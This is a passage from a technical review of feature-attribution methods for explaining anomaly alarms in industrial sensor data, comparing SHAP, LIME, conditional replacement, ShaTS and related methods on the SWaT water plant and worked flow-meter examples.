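The same difficulty limits a theorem by El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. The theorem assumes that the input being explained is valid. Under that assumption, if two models give identical outputs in every valid state, an explanation method that runs them only in valid states must explain them identically. A method that also runs them in invalid states can explain them differently, even though no one could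 tell the models apart in normal use.

Their experiments on intrusion detectors gave mixed results for the rules. In six of 12 settings, standard LIME selected the same top features on every run. When the samples had to obey the rules, the average overlap between runs in those six settings fell to 0.575, so the repeatability had depended on how LIME drew its samples. LIME with the rules ranked a deliberately disturbed feature first in 15% of cases, against 6% for standard LIME. On a test of faithfulness to neural networks, the rules lowered LIME's average score from 0.28 to −0.07 but barely changed SHAP's. That test replaces the top-ranked features with their means, which can break the rules again, so it may penalise explanations that follow them.

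### Similar windows for energy data

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, tested similar windows on meter readings from a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office building. They trained ten kinds of network to forecast consumption from the previous 48 hours of ten inputs, such as past consumption, temperature and the hour of the day. They flagged an anomaly when the forecast error was unusually large.

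They attribute the instability of Kernel SHAP to its random background data. SHAP measures every reading against the background, so a different draw gives different values. Flow meter 1's value, for example, is 6 minus twice the average flow in the background. If the flow has a standard deviation of 1, that value has a standard deviation of 2 when the background is a single random window and 0.2 when it is 100 random windows. A larger random sample makes the values more stable, but they converge to 6 and −2, which rank the meters in the wrong order.

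Noorchenarboo and Grolinger instead chose 100 training windows for each alarm:

1. Train a random forest on the same data and record how important each input is to it overall.
2. Apply the exponential function to these importances, to give the important inputs more weight.
3. Compare the alarm with every training window by weighted cosine similarity.
4. Use the 100 most similar windows as the background.

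In one alarm from the home, the network forecast a consumption of 1.60 and the meter recorded 4.75. Kernel SHAP ranked the month and other calendar inputs highest when the background was random, but ranked past consumption and the weather highest when the background consisted of similar windows. This is plausible, since calendar inputs can explain little when the background comes from the same time of year.

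They applied five explanation methods to each of the five data sets and measured how much the attributions varied from one alarm to another. Variability fell in all 25 combinations, by 38% on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. The results for Kernel SHAP and LIME were:

| Data set | Reduction, Kernel SHAP | Reduction, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 44% | 48% |
| Factory | 70% | 21% |
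| Clinic | 36% | 18% |
| Shop | 32% | 4% |
| Office building | 52% | 36% |

These figures are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger did not rerun the method on the same alarm, which would have tested stability directly. Different alarms can have different causes, so their explanations should vary. A method that assigned zero to every input would also score perfectly on this measure.

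Part of the reduction is also automatic. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its reading and the background average. A background that resembles the alarm therefore shrinks the values, even if the explanation is no better. The study had no known causes to check the explanations against. Takeishi and Kawahara's tests, in which the disturbed feature was known, are better evidence for using similar windows as the background.

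A weakness of cosine similarity is that it compares the proportions of two windows and ignores their size, so it rates the normal readings (1, 1) and (3, 3) as equally similar to (3, 1). In the first table, those two backgrounds lead to opposite rankings.

### Matching the other sensors

A search for windows that resemble the whole alarm also tries to match the faulty readings. Mishra and colleagues avoid this, at least for the sensor under test, by leaving that sensor out of the comparison. Let $W$ be the alarm window, $W_{-j}$ the same window without sensor $j$, and $W'_j$ a replacement series for that sensor. They define a marginal and a conditional attribution:

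$$\phi_j^{\text{marg}}=\mathbb{E}_{W'_j\sim p(W_j)}\bigl[f(W)-f(W_{-j},W'_j)\bigr]$$

$$\phi_j^{\text{cond}}=\mathbb{E}_{W'_j\sim p(W_j\mid W_{-j})}\bigl[f(W)-f(W_{-j},W'_j)\bigr]$$

Both formulas give the average drop in the anomaly score when a normal series replaces the readings of sensor $j$. The marginal formula draws that series from all of the sensor's readings in normal operation, while the conditional formula draws it only from those that occur when the other sensors behave as they do in $W_{-j}$.

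No one can write down that conditional distribution for a plant with 51 sensors, so Mishra and colleagues approximate it with real windows:

1. Leave out the readings of sensor $j$.
2. Compress the rest of the window into a few numbers, and find the three normal windows whose numbers are closest.
3. Copy the series of sensor $j$ from each of these three windows into the alarm window, and run the detector.
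4. Subtract each of the three scores from the alarm's score, and average the differences.

For SWaT, this takes 154 runs, three for each of the 51 sensors and one for the alarm itself. Applying the same procedure to single readings or short stretches gives a map of when each sensor mattered. According to the paper, adding up the map over time gives the sensor's total, but this holds only if the detector's score has no interactions between time steps.

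The method compresses each window because a window holds 2,550 readings. A distance computed on all of them treats every reading alike, so harmless fluctuations in many sensors can hide a real similarity. One version uses a variational autoencoder to describe each window by a probability distribution over eight hidden variables. The other uses UMAP to place similar windows near each other in a ten-dimensional space. Both versions found more useful neighbours than a search of the raw readings did, and using more than three neighbours improved accuracy only slightly.

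An encoder trained on complete windows needs some value in place of the sensor left out, but the formulas do not specify one. The method for choosing replacement values therefore seems to need a replacement value itself.

This method is a subtractive replacement test with carefully chosen replacement values, and it does not compute Shapley values. It found the faulty sensors in SWaT more often than Kernel SHAP did, but the two methods differ in both their replacement values and their coalitions, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference helped.

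Mishra and colleagues also compared random and matched windows directly, keeping the method fixed. In their heat maps, several sensors are wrongly highlighted with random windows, while the attribution is concentrated on the faulty sensor with matched windows. The heat maps illustrate the benefit of matching, but they give no accuracy figures for this comparison.

### How far apart can the two formulas be?

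Mishra and colleagues prove a limit on the gap:

$$\bigl|\phi_j^{\text{cond}}-\phi_j^{\text{marg}}\bigr|\;\le\;L\cdot W_1\bigl(p(W_j\mid W_{-j}),\,p(W_j)\bigr)$$

The constant $L$ bounds the detector's sensitivity to sensor $j$, so changing that sensor's series by a distance $r$ changes the score by at most $L\,r$. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. If each distribution were a pile of sand, $W_1$ would be the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other.

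In the proof, the alarm's own score $f(W)$ appears in both formulas and cancels, which leaves the difference between two average scores after replacement. We can pair each conditional replacement series with a marginal one. The scores in a pair differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the two series, so the averages differ by at most $L$ times the average distance. The smallest average distance over all pairings is $W_1$.

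In the flow meter example, the conditional replacement for a meter is whatever the other meter reads, and the marginal one is again 0.

| | Conditional | Marginal | Gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter 1 (healthy) | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Meter 2 (stuck) | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 9 = −5 | 9 | 6 × 3 = 18 |

The bound is larger for meter 2 because its two replacement values, 3 and 0, are further apart and the score is steeper between them. For a squared error, $L$ exists only over a limited range of readings, because the slope keeps growing with the error.

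The paper calls the gap a bias of the marginal formula. The inequality does not establish that, because it treats the two formulas alike and does not show which one is right. It also sets only an upper limit on the gap, so the gap can be large when sensors are strongly correlated but does not have to be.

### Two meters cannot settle it, but three can

Under conditional replacement, a missing flow meter gets the value that the other one implies, so every coalition scores 0 except the full one, which scores 4. Takeishi and Kawahara's method gave the same four scores, and the Shapley values are again 2 and 2. Removing one meter at a time gives values of 4 and 4, which add up to twice the score. The meters tie either way, because a single broken relation between two readings is not enough to tell which one is wrong. When the healthy meter is removed, conditional replacement treats the stuck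 meter's reading of 1 as the true flow and fills in a value from normal states with that flow.

Suppose the pipe also has a third meter, which correctly reads 3. If the score is the sum of the squared differences between all three pairs, the readings (3, 1, 3) give a score of 8. When the remaining meters disagree, the closest normal state is at their average, so a missing meter gets that value. For the raw errors, each meter's prediction is the average of the other two.

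| | Raw error | SHAP, mean of 0 | SHAP, conditional | One at a time, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter 1 (healthy) | 1 | 6 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Meter 2 (stuck) | 4 | −4 | 4.67 | 8 |
| Meter 3 (healthy) | 1 | 6 | 1.67 | 2 |

Conditional replacement now ranks the stuck meter first by a wide margin. SHAP with the mean still ranks it last, even though the readings contain enough information to identify it. Raw-error ranking also puts the stuck meter first and needs no extra runs, so conditional replacement has no advantage over it here. A pump's speed or the rate at which a tank fills could serve as the third measurement instead of a flow meter.

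### True to the model or true to the data

Conditional replacement nonetheless faces a serious theoretical objection. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal replacement is the right method and that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to treat it as only an approximation. They distinguish a property of the world from the number entered into the model to represent it. The model's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations among the properties themselves. Measuring an input's effect therefore means setting it directly and leaving the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, as in an experiment.

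Their example is a model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which does not use its second input. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the difference of ½ is divided between the two inputs. Marginal replacement gives all of it to $x_1$. Under conditional replacement, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so $x_1$ and the unused $x_2$ each get ¼.

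They also ran numerical tests on linear models, and marginal replacement came closer to the correct attribution. But they define the correct attribution as the coefficient times the distance from the mean, which is exactly what marginal replacement gives for a linear model, so the two-input example is the stronger argument.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a diabetes model. Seven of its ten inputs had no influence on the output, yet conditional replacement gave them non-zero values. Sundararajan and Najmi also describe a problem with continuous readings. If no training record shares an exact reading with the record being explained, fixing any one reading leaves only the explained record as a match. Every input then gets an equal share, whatever the model computes. Accepting records that are close solves this, but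 the attributions change with the definition of "close", and the two found no clear rule for choosing one. Mishra and colleagues' use of three neighbours is one such definition.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single fixed baseline, though they acknowledge that it is likely to produce unrealistic inputs. This is a serious drawback for anomaly detectors, which are designed to react to such inputs.

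Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. In a test on loans, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the mean. The predicted risk of default fell much further when marginal SHAP had chosen the features, because conditional SHAP had spread credit to features the model did not use. In a test on cancer data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the true genes in this test, because the model had picked some genes and dropped others that carried similar information.

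This seems to suggest marginal replacement for explaining the score and conditional replacement for finding the fault, but the gene result does not apply so easily to sensors. Spreading credit over correlated genes is useful to a biologist looking for candidates. An operator looking for one broken sensor wants the credit concentrated on that sensor, since the sensors correlated with it are mostly healthy.

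The objection about ignored inputs is also weaker for the detectors discussed here, because every sensor's reading enters at least its own term in the reconstruction error. It does not apply at all to the one-at-a-time method of Mishra and colleagues. If the detector does not use a sensor, replacing that sensor's readings leaves the score unchanged, so the sensor's value is 0 whatever the source of the replacements. The problem arises only in smaller coalitions, where one sensor's reading determines the replacement for another's.

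*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third approach, which uses knowledge of which inputs affect which others and separates an input's direct effect on the output from its effect through other inputs. In the SWaT attack on the tank level sensor LIT-301, a causal calculation could attribute the pump's unusual behaviour to that sensor, as well as the sensor's own, if someone first supplies a diagram with an arrow from the level reading to the pump.

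## How do the methods cope with long windows and many sensors?

If SHAP treats each of the 2,550 readings in a 50-step SWaT window as a player, there are $2^{2550}$ coalitions, a number with 768 digits. Exact Shapley values are therefore infeasible to compute, and a practical method has to sample the coalitions, reduce the number of players, or replace one sensor at a time instead of using coalitions.

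### Counting the detector's runs

Franco de la Peña and colleagues compared their method, ShaTS, with Kernel SHAP on ten-step windows from the SWaT water plant. Each step has 69 columns, because a valve or pump with several states takes up several columns. A window therefore has 690 inputs, and Kernel SHAP's usual rule (twice the number of inputs plus 2,048) gives 3,428 coalitions. With 500 background windows for each coalition, one explanation takes about 1.7 million detector runs.

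Even this sample is small. It has about five coalitions for each of the 690 values that Kernel SHAP must estimate, while there are 237,705 possible coalitions of just two readings. For 2,550 inputs, the same rule gives 7,148 coalitions, fewer than three per value, so the estimates tend to get noisier as the window grows.

Replacing one sensor at a time takes far fewer runs because it ignores almost all the coalitions. With the same 500 background windows, the 44 sensors that vary in this data would need 22,001 runs, about one seventy-eighth as many. With three matched windows per sensor, as Mishra and colleagues use, they would need 133.

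### Grouping before or after attribution

An operator usually wants one value per sensor. A method can produce this by adding up the values of the sensor's readings after attribution, or by treating the whole sensor as a single player during attribution.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, calculated how much grouping inputs before attribution reduces the computation. The Shapley formula has $2^{M-1}$ terms for $M$ inputs and $2^{G-1}$ for $G$ groups, so going from 50 inputs to five groups reduces the number of terms by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. They also proved that grouping first gives the same result as summing the individual Shapley values within each group if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are independent of each other. A detector that compares sensors with one another does not meet the first condition, and data from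 a plant do not meet the second because the sensor readings depend on one another.

Computing Shapley values for individual readings and then summing them by sensor can give different results from treating each sensor as a single player. Suppose a detector adds 6 to its score only if two readings from sensor A and one from sensor B all keep their real values. With readings as players, each reading gets 2, so A totals 4 and B totals 2. With sensors as players, A and B get 3 each. Summing afterwards favours A only because A has more readings in the interaction. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer this method, since it takes longer and its sums are generally not proper Shapley values.

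Time steps can also be grouped. *TimeSHAP* (2020) merges the oldest steps into one player, on the grounds that recurrent networks seldom retain much from the distant past. Merging the oldest 40 of 50 steps leaves 11 players and 2,048 coalitions. This is risky when an alarm comes late, because the merged steps may contain the start of the fault.

If nobody has defined the groups, a program can learn them. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) clusters sensors by how strongly they depend on each other in the training data. For each cluster, it then cuts the window wherever the distribution of the cluster's readings shifts. Each player is one cluster of sensors during one stretch of time. On data from a power transformer, this reduced 896 readings to about 24 players.

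They tested the result by replacing the highest-ranked readings with their means and measuring how much the model's error grew. Their method did best on all four data sets. On the transformer data, treating each sensor separately lowered its result from 25.9 to 18.2, while cutting the window into equal lengths lowered it only to 23.3. These were classification and forecasting tasks, though. The clusters also have a drawback for fault-finding, because the two flow meters would share a cluster, which would get the whole score of 4. This correctly shows that something is wrong between them, but the operator still has to find out which one is broken.

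Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series into segments for SHAP in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*. They also found little benefit from elaborate segmentation. The number of segments mattered more than the segmentation method, and segments of equal length beat most of the alternatives. In the TS-MULE tests of LIME, however, the placement of the cuts could make an explanation worse than chance, so the finding may not carry over to other explanation methods and models.

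### ShaTS on the water plant

ShaTS offers three ways to group the readings in a window, and each answers a different question.

| Groups | Number on SWaT | Coalition budget per value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 10 | 200 | When did the readings look abnormal? |
| Sensors | 44 | 880 | Which sensor is responsible? |
| Plant stages | 6 | 120 | Which part of the plant is responsible? |

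The exact version goes through every coalition of groups. The sampled version relies on a Shapley value being an average of averages, one for each size of coalition that the sensor can join. For 44 sensors, the sizes run from 0 to 43. ShaTS draws random coalitions of each size, with more draws for larger sizes, for example about four with one other sensor and 31 with 42 others. For the six plant stages, each stage can join only 32 coalitions, and the budget covers all of them, so there is no sampling error.

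The budget of 880 draws applies to each sensor separately, and each draw requires the detector's output with and without that sensor. If the program reuses no results, 44 sensors and 500 background windows need about 39 million detector runs, many more than Kernel SHAP needs. Grouping by sensor therefore doesn't necessarily reduce computation, but it leaves far fewer values to estimate. ShaTS has hundreds of coalitions per value, compared with about five for Kernel SHAP.

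Unlike most of the detectors discussed so far, this one learned from labelled attacks. It is a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the window forwards and backwards and outputs the probability of an attack. The researchers cut the recording into pieces of 1,000 seconds and used 80% of each piece for training and validation and the rest for testing, so parts of one long attack could be in both sets. The explanations may therefore show how the network recognises an attack from its training data. Attacks also make up 12.1% of the background windows, so the values that replace a "removed" sensor's readings sometimes come from an attack.

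The detector caught 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. For each one, Franco de la Peña and colleagues calculated every sensor's share of the total attribution and averaged it over the attack. They report that the attacked sensor ranked first in 14 cases with ShaTS and in six with Kernel SHAP, although their list of individual attacks supports only 13 and five. The attacked stage ranked first in 19 cases with ShaTS and in eight with Kernel SHAP.

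ShaTS also gave more concentrated attributions. In an attack on the conductivity analyser AIT504, it assigned that sensor 91.7% of the attribution, while Kernel SHAP assigned it 17.8% and another sensor 17.9%. When the target was the valve MV303, neither method identified it, but ShaTS assigned 70.8% to the correct stage, against 39.4% for Kernel SHAP. When the groups were time steps, the ShaTS attribution shifted to the oldest steps as the window moved past the end of an attack, until only the first step still mattered.

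Franco de la Peña and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping each sensor's readings together in time. Their experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because ShaTS also had many more coalitions for each value than Kernel SHAP. With so few samples, Kernel SHAP would give scattered results even if grouping afterwards did no harm. The labelled attacks don't fully explain the improvement either, since Mishra and colleagues also found ShaTS well ahead of Kernel SHAP with detectors trained only on normal data.

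### Running times

SWaT logs its readings once a second, so Franco de la Peña and colleagues set one second per window as the limit for real-time use. They varied the window from two to 60 steps, with 2,000 coalitions and 40 background windows. ShaTS's running time barely changed, because it calculates 44 values at any window length. Kernel SHAP has to calculate 4,140 values for a 60-step window, and it soon exceeded the one-second limit as the window grew.

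Kernel SHAP often needed more than the graphics card's 16 gigabytes of memory. With 8,000 coalitions and 320 background windows, it used up the computer's main memory as well. ShaTS always fit in the card's memory. Some of this advantage may come from the software, since Kernel SHAP ran only the detector on the card, not the Shapley calculation.

Other timing measurements give a different order. Mishra and colleagues timed explanations of 50-step SWaT windows at 18.7 seconds for Kernel SHAP and 21.8 seconds for ShaTS. Both versions of their own method took about 22 seconds, although scoring the sensors needs only 154 detector runs. Kim and Park gave every method the same sampling budget on the transformer data. At the largest budget, Kernel SHAP took 0.026 seconds and their own method took 0.47 seconds.

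The number of detector runs does not reliably predict the waiting time, which also depends on the software, the hardware and the sampling budget. A 20-second wait is usually acceptable for a single alarm but too long for a display that updates every second.

### Adding up over time

Grouping after attribution requires a rule for combining a sensor's attributions over time. Mishra and colleagues add the signed attributions, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. *TempShap* (2026), a method for forecasting models, prevents this by averaging the absolute values.

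The two rules can rank the flow meters differently. Suppose the window has two time steps, the score is the sum of the squared differences, and meter 2 is stuck at 2 while the true flow falls from 3 to 1. With a replacement value of 0, SHAP gives these values:

| | Step 1, readings (3, 2) | Step 2, readings (1, 2) | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter 1 (healthy) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
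| Meter 2 (stuck) | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Summing the signed attributions ranks the healthy meter first and makes the stuck one look irrelevant. Summing their absolute values gives a tie. Treating each meter as a single player in the Shapley calculation doesn't prevent the cancellation, because the healthy meter still scores 2 and the stuck one 0.

Absolute sums no longer divide the score among the sensors. In the example they add up to 8, although the score is 2. They also accumulate sampling noise. Suppose a sensor has no real effect, but each of its 50 estimated values is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The signed errors mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 0.7 above or below zero, while the absolute values add up to about 4. Absolute sums can therefore rank irrelevant sensors too high when Kernel SHAP has only a few coalitions per value.

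Segments of unequal length can also distort sensor totals, because some programs give every time step the full value of its segment. A segment of 40 steps with a value of 2 then adds 80 to its sensor's total, while a segment of two steps with a value of 1 adds 2. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide each segment's value evenly among its time steps, which preserves the total and improved the explanations in most of the cases they tested. The two tests they used treat signs differently. One ranks time steps by absolute value, and the other ignores every step whose value is not positive.

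A long window can also make the fault harder to find. Mishra and colleagues tested their method with windows of 5 to 500 steps and measured the share of truly faulty sensors among the top three. With the variational autoencoder, the share was 59% at five steps, 54% at 50 and 29% at 200. They chose 50 steps for their main experiments as a compromise between having enough context over time and locating the fault accurately.

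### Redundant sensors share the credit

Industrial plants often have several sensors measuring the same quantity, and SHAP divides the credit among them. Suppose a tank overheats and three interchangeable thermometers together add 6 to the anomaly score, while a valve that opened in response adds 3. By symmetry, each thermometer gets 2, so the valve ranks first even though the temperature was the problem. With $k$ interchangeable thermometers, each gets $1/k$ of their combined credit, so ten would get 0.6 each.

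*Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) derives the Shapley values of two perfectly correlated inputs from the random order in which inputs are added. An input contributes its full amount if it is added before the other and almost nothing if it is added after. Each order occurs half the time, so the input's Shapley value is about half what it would be without the other.

When an input is duplicated, the copies' values may not add up to the original value. *What makes you unique?* (2021) calculates how an exact duplicate affects a Shapley value that measures how much information a variable carries. Suppose variable 1 carries 1 unit of information by itself and 0.4 units once variable 2 is known. Without a duplicate, its value is 0.7. With one, the original and the copy get 0.4 each, or 0.8 together, so duplicating a measurement increases its total credit at the expense of variable 2. In an experiment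 in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020), adding redundant inputs to a network changed SHAP's results substantially, and summing the values of the redundant inputs did not recover the earlier values.

A sensor near the start of a causal chain can rank low even when no other sensor duplicates it. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which $X_1$ drives $X_2$, $X_2$ drives $X_3$, and $X_3$ drives the outcome, with random noise added at each step. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. Averaged over all six orders in which the variables can be added, the Shapley values are 1/3 for $X_1$, 5/6 for $X_2$ and 11/6 for $X_3$. This ranking would put $X_1$ last even if the fault began there.

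Leaving out one sensor at a time can miss redundant sensors completely. *Feature Importance* (2023) notes that dropping one of two perfectly correlated inputs doesn't reduce a model's accuracy, so this test gives that input zero importance. The same happens with an anomaly score that uses only the highest of the three thermometer readings. When one reading is replaced, the other two keep the score high, so all three thermometers get zero importance.

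When sensors duplicate each other, LIME and counterfactuals can pick one and ignore the rest. If LIME is limited to showing one of three identical thermometers, its choice depends on the random samples. A sparse counterfactual lowers one thermometer's reading if that is enough to end the alarm, and which one it lowers depends on the optimiser. The operator sees a short, definite answer, but another run might name a different thermometer.

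Something similar may have happened in the ShaTS experiment. In two attacks involving pump P101, ShaTS gave 88% and 92% of the attribution to P102, the standby pump beside it. Either P102 reacted to the attack or the network had learned to rely on it, and the percentages are consistent with both.

Grouping interchangeable sensors before attribution solves the ranking problem in the first example, because the thermometers together get an attribution of 6 and the valve gets 3. Grouping works well for faults in the process, because every sensor in the group registers them. If only one thermometer has failed, the three no longer agree, and the group's attribution doesn't show which one is broken.

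### Interactions between sensors

A single value per sensor also hides which sensors act together. The flow meters' score of 4 has three parts:

$$(x_1-x_2)^2=x_1^2+x_2^2-2x_1x_2=9+1-6$$

The last part, −6, comes from the interaction between the two meters. *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that the Shapley formula splits every interaction equally, so each meter gets −3, and their individual effects of 9 and 1 become Shapley values of 6 and −2. An operator cannot tell from these two values that the meters interact.

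Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, argue that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are impractical for large water systems because they neglect such interactions. They propose a surrogate called a factorization machine, which comes from recommendation systems:

$$\hat{y}=b+\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}\langle \mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j\rangle\,x_i x_j$$

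The first sum is an ordinary linear model. The second gives every pair of sensors a weight. With 51 sensors, that makes 1,275 weights, too many to fit separately from a few samples. The factorization machine learns a list $\mathbf{v}_i$ of ten numbers for each sensor, 510 in all, and the weight of a pair is the dot product of its two sensors' lists.

When the detector raises an alarm, the program fits the surrogate much as LIME would, using small random noise and a penalty that pushes unimportant weights towards zero. The operator can look at the pair weights or use a combined score that mixes each sensor's own weight with the sum of its pair weights.

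On the flow meters, with small noise around (3, 1) and no penalty, the fit gives weights of 6 for meter 1, 2 for meter 2 and −2 for the pair. The pair weight shows the interaction, which SHAP does not. But because both meters belong to the pair, its weight adds the same amount to each meter's combined score, and the healthy meter still ranks first.

Avdalović and colleagues tested the method on SWaT with an LSTM forecaster. The average rank in this table is the attacked sensor's position divided by the number of sensors, so lower is better. The factorization machine's row shows results with single sensors and pairs weighted equally.

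| Method | Average rank, all attacks | In top five, all attacks | Average rank, multi-sensor attacks | Ranked first, multi-sensor attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine | 0.34 | 18% | 0.15 | 25% |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 21% | 0.19 | 10% |
| LEMNA | 0.30 | 20% | 0.20 | 10% |
| LIME | 0.36 | 10% | 0.17 | 0% |

The paper's main claim is that its method improves on SHAP and LEMNA by about 20% for attacks on several sensors. That moves the attacked sensor from about tenth place to about eighth out of 51, and the detector caught only eight such attacks. Over all the SWaT attacks, SHAP and LEMNA had better average ranks and top-five results than the paper's method. On single-sensor attacks in the WADI test bed, SHAP ranked the right sensor first 71% of the time, compared with at most 56% for the factorization machine.

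The pair weights did look sensible in an attack on two chemical analysers, AIT402 and AIT502, where they showed a strong link between the two. But the surrogate's linear weights already ranked both among the top three contributors, so the operator would have found them without the pair weights.

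## When do the methods agree, and why do they disagree?

The eight explanations of the flow-meter alarm differ in size, in sign and sometimes in order. Meter 1 correctly reads 3, meter 2 is stuck at 1, and the score is $(x_1-x_2)^2=4$. Methods that need fixed replacement values use the meters' means, which are both 0.

| Method | Meter 1 (healthy) | Meter 2 (stuck) | First by signed value | First by absolute value |
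|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 4 | 4 | Tie | Tie |
| SHAP | 6 | −2 | Healthy | Healthy |
| LIME, small noise | 4 | −4 | Healthy | Tie |
| LIME, on/off with equal weights | 6 | −2 | Healthy | Healthy |
| Additive replacement | 9 | 1 | Healthy | Healthy |
| Subtractive replacement | 3 | −5 | Healthy | Stuck |
| SHAP, conditional replacement | 2 | 2 | Tie | Tie |
| One at a time, conditional replacement | 4 | 4 | Tie | Tie |

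No method ranks the stuck meter first by signed value. The subtractive test ranks it first by absolute value, but only by luck. The −5 means that the score would rise from 4 to 9 if meter 2 read 0 instead of 1, which does not indicate a fault. If meter 1 had stuck at 3 while the true flow was 1, every number in the table would be the same, and the subtractive test would rank the healthy meter first by absolute value.

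### When the numbers have to match

Suppose the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each sensor, so that $f(x)=\sum_j g_j(x_j)$, and all the methods use the same replacement values $b$. For any coalition $S$ that leaves out sensor $i$,

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=g_i(x_i)-g_i(b_i)$$

because every other sensor contributes the same amount to both scores and cancels. The difference is therefore the same for every coalition. The additive test measures it for the empty coalition, the subtractive test measures it for the coalition of all the other sensors, and SHAP averages it over all coalitions. All three must give the same number.

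On/off LIME gives that number too, if it has enough samples and no complexity penalty. The kernel width doesn't matter because the score is exactly linear in the switches. The proof also covers marginal replacement, with $g_i(b_i)$ averaged over the background windows. It fails for conditional replacement because adding a sensor to the coalition changes the replacement values of the sensors still missing.

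LIME with small noise measures slopes, so it can disagree with the other methods even here. If the score is $x_1^2+10x_2^2$ and the readings are (3, 0.5), the other methods give 9 and 2.5, but the slopes are 6 and 10, so LIME ranks the second reading above the first.

Few useful detectors meet the condition. A reconstruction error is a sum with one term per sensor, but each term also depends on the other sensors through the prediction. A detector that did meet the condition could not check whether two sensors agree. For example, with the score $x_1^2+x_2^2$, SHAP and both replacement tests would all give the flow meters 9 and 1. But the detector would give the alarm a score of 10 and two healthy meters that both read 3 a score of 18, so it could not recognise the fault.

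### Where the differences come from

Three rows of the table differ because of the interaction between the two meters, which contributes −6 to the score. The additive test leaves it out, SHAP assigns half of it to each meter, and the subtractive test assigns all of it to each meter. None of these treatments is an error, and the detector's output alone gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

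Different replacement values separate the two SHAP rows, and different neighbourhoods separate the two LIME rows.

Signs also can't be compared directly across methods, because the same sign can have different meanings. A positive SHAP value means that a reading raised the score compared with its replacement, while a positive LIME slope means that a higher reading would raise the score further. A counterfactual that lowers meter 1 from 3 to 2 records a change of −1, but this change and SHAP's +6 both support the conclusion that the meter's high reading keeps the score up.

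Giving two methods the same background data removes only one source of disagreement. Franco de la Peña and colleagues did this with Kernel SHAP and their own method, ShaTS, but the two still grouped the readings differently and sampled different numbers of coalitions for each value.

The remaining difference is which output a method explains, such as the total error or the prediction for one sensor. A line of criticism concerns this choice.

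### Explaining the prediction instead of the error

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021) first objected, in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, that SHAP and LIME explain a model's prediction $f(x)$ without regard to the observed value $y$.

Explaining $f(x)-y$ instead of $f(x)$ does not fix the problem, because SHAP and LIME give the same attributions either way, as Idé and Abe later proved. Both methods alter the inputs while keeping the observed $y$ fixed, so subtracting $y$ shifts every output by the same amount. SHAP uses only differences between outputs, so the shift cancels. In LIME's regression, the shift changes only the intercept.

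Idé and colleagues illustrated the problem with a function shaped like a Mexican hat. The prediction at the test point was about 0.1. LIME gave the first input a slope of −0.29 whether the observed value was 0.2 (too high) or 0 (too low). Shapley values didn't distinguish the two cases either.

Their alternative, likelihood compensation, looks for a correction $\delta$ to the inputs that would make the observation normal:

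$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\left\{\frac{\bigl[y-f(x+\delta)\bigr]^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\delta_i^2+\nu\sum_i|\delta_i|\right\}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the usual squared error for similar inputs. If errors follow a bell curve, reducing the first term makes the observation $y$ more likely. The other two terms keep the corrections small and few. An optimiser estimates the slopes of $f$ near the current inputs, adjusts them to reduce the total, and repeats. The method closely resembles a counterfactual search with the observed value as its target, and it needs no background data.

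The proof about $f(x)-y$ does not extend to the squared error, because squaring makes the effect of $y$ depend on the inputs. A small linear model shows the effect. Suppose temperature contributes 3 and humidity contributes 1 to a building's predicted energy use, and both have replacement values of 0. Each table cell gives the values for temperature and humidity, and the last column assumes very weak penalties.

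| Observed use | SHAP, prediction | SHAP, prediction minus observation | SHAP, squared error | LIME slopes, squared error | Likelihood compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 6, 2 | 6, 6 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| 4 (as predicted) | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | −12, −4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 10 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | −48, −16 | −12, −12 | 3, 3 |

Explaining the squared error makes the SHAP and LIME values depend on the observation. When the building uses 10, both SHAP values are negative because the real temperature and humidity bring the prediction closer to 10 than the replacement values would. Neither input therefore accounts for the excess.

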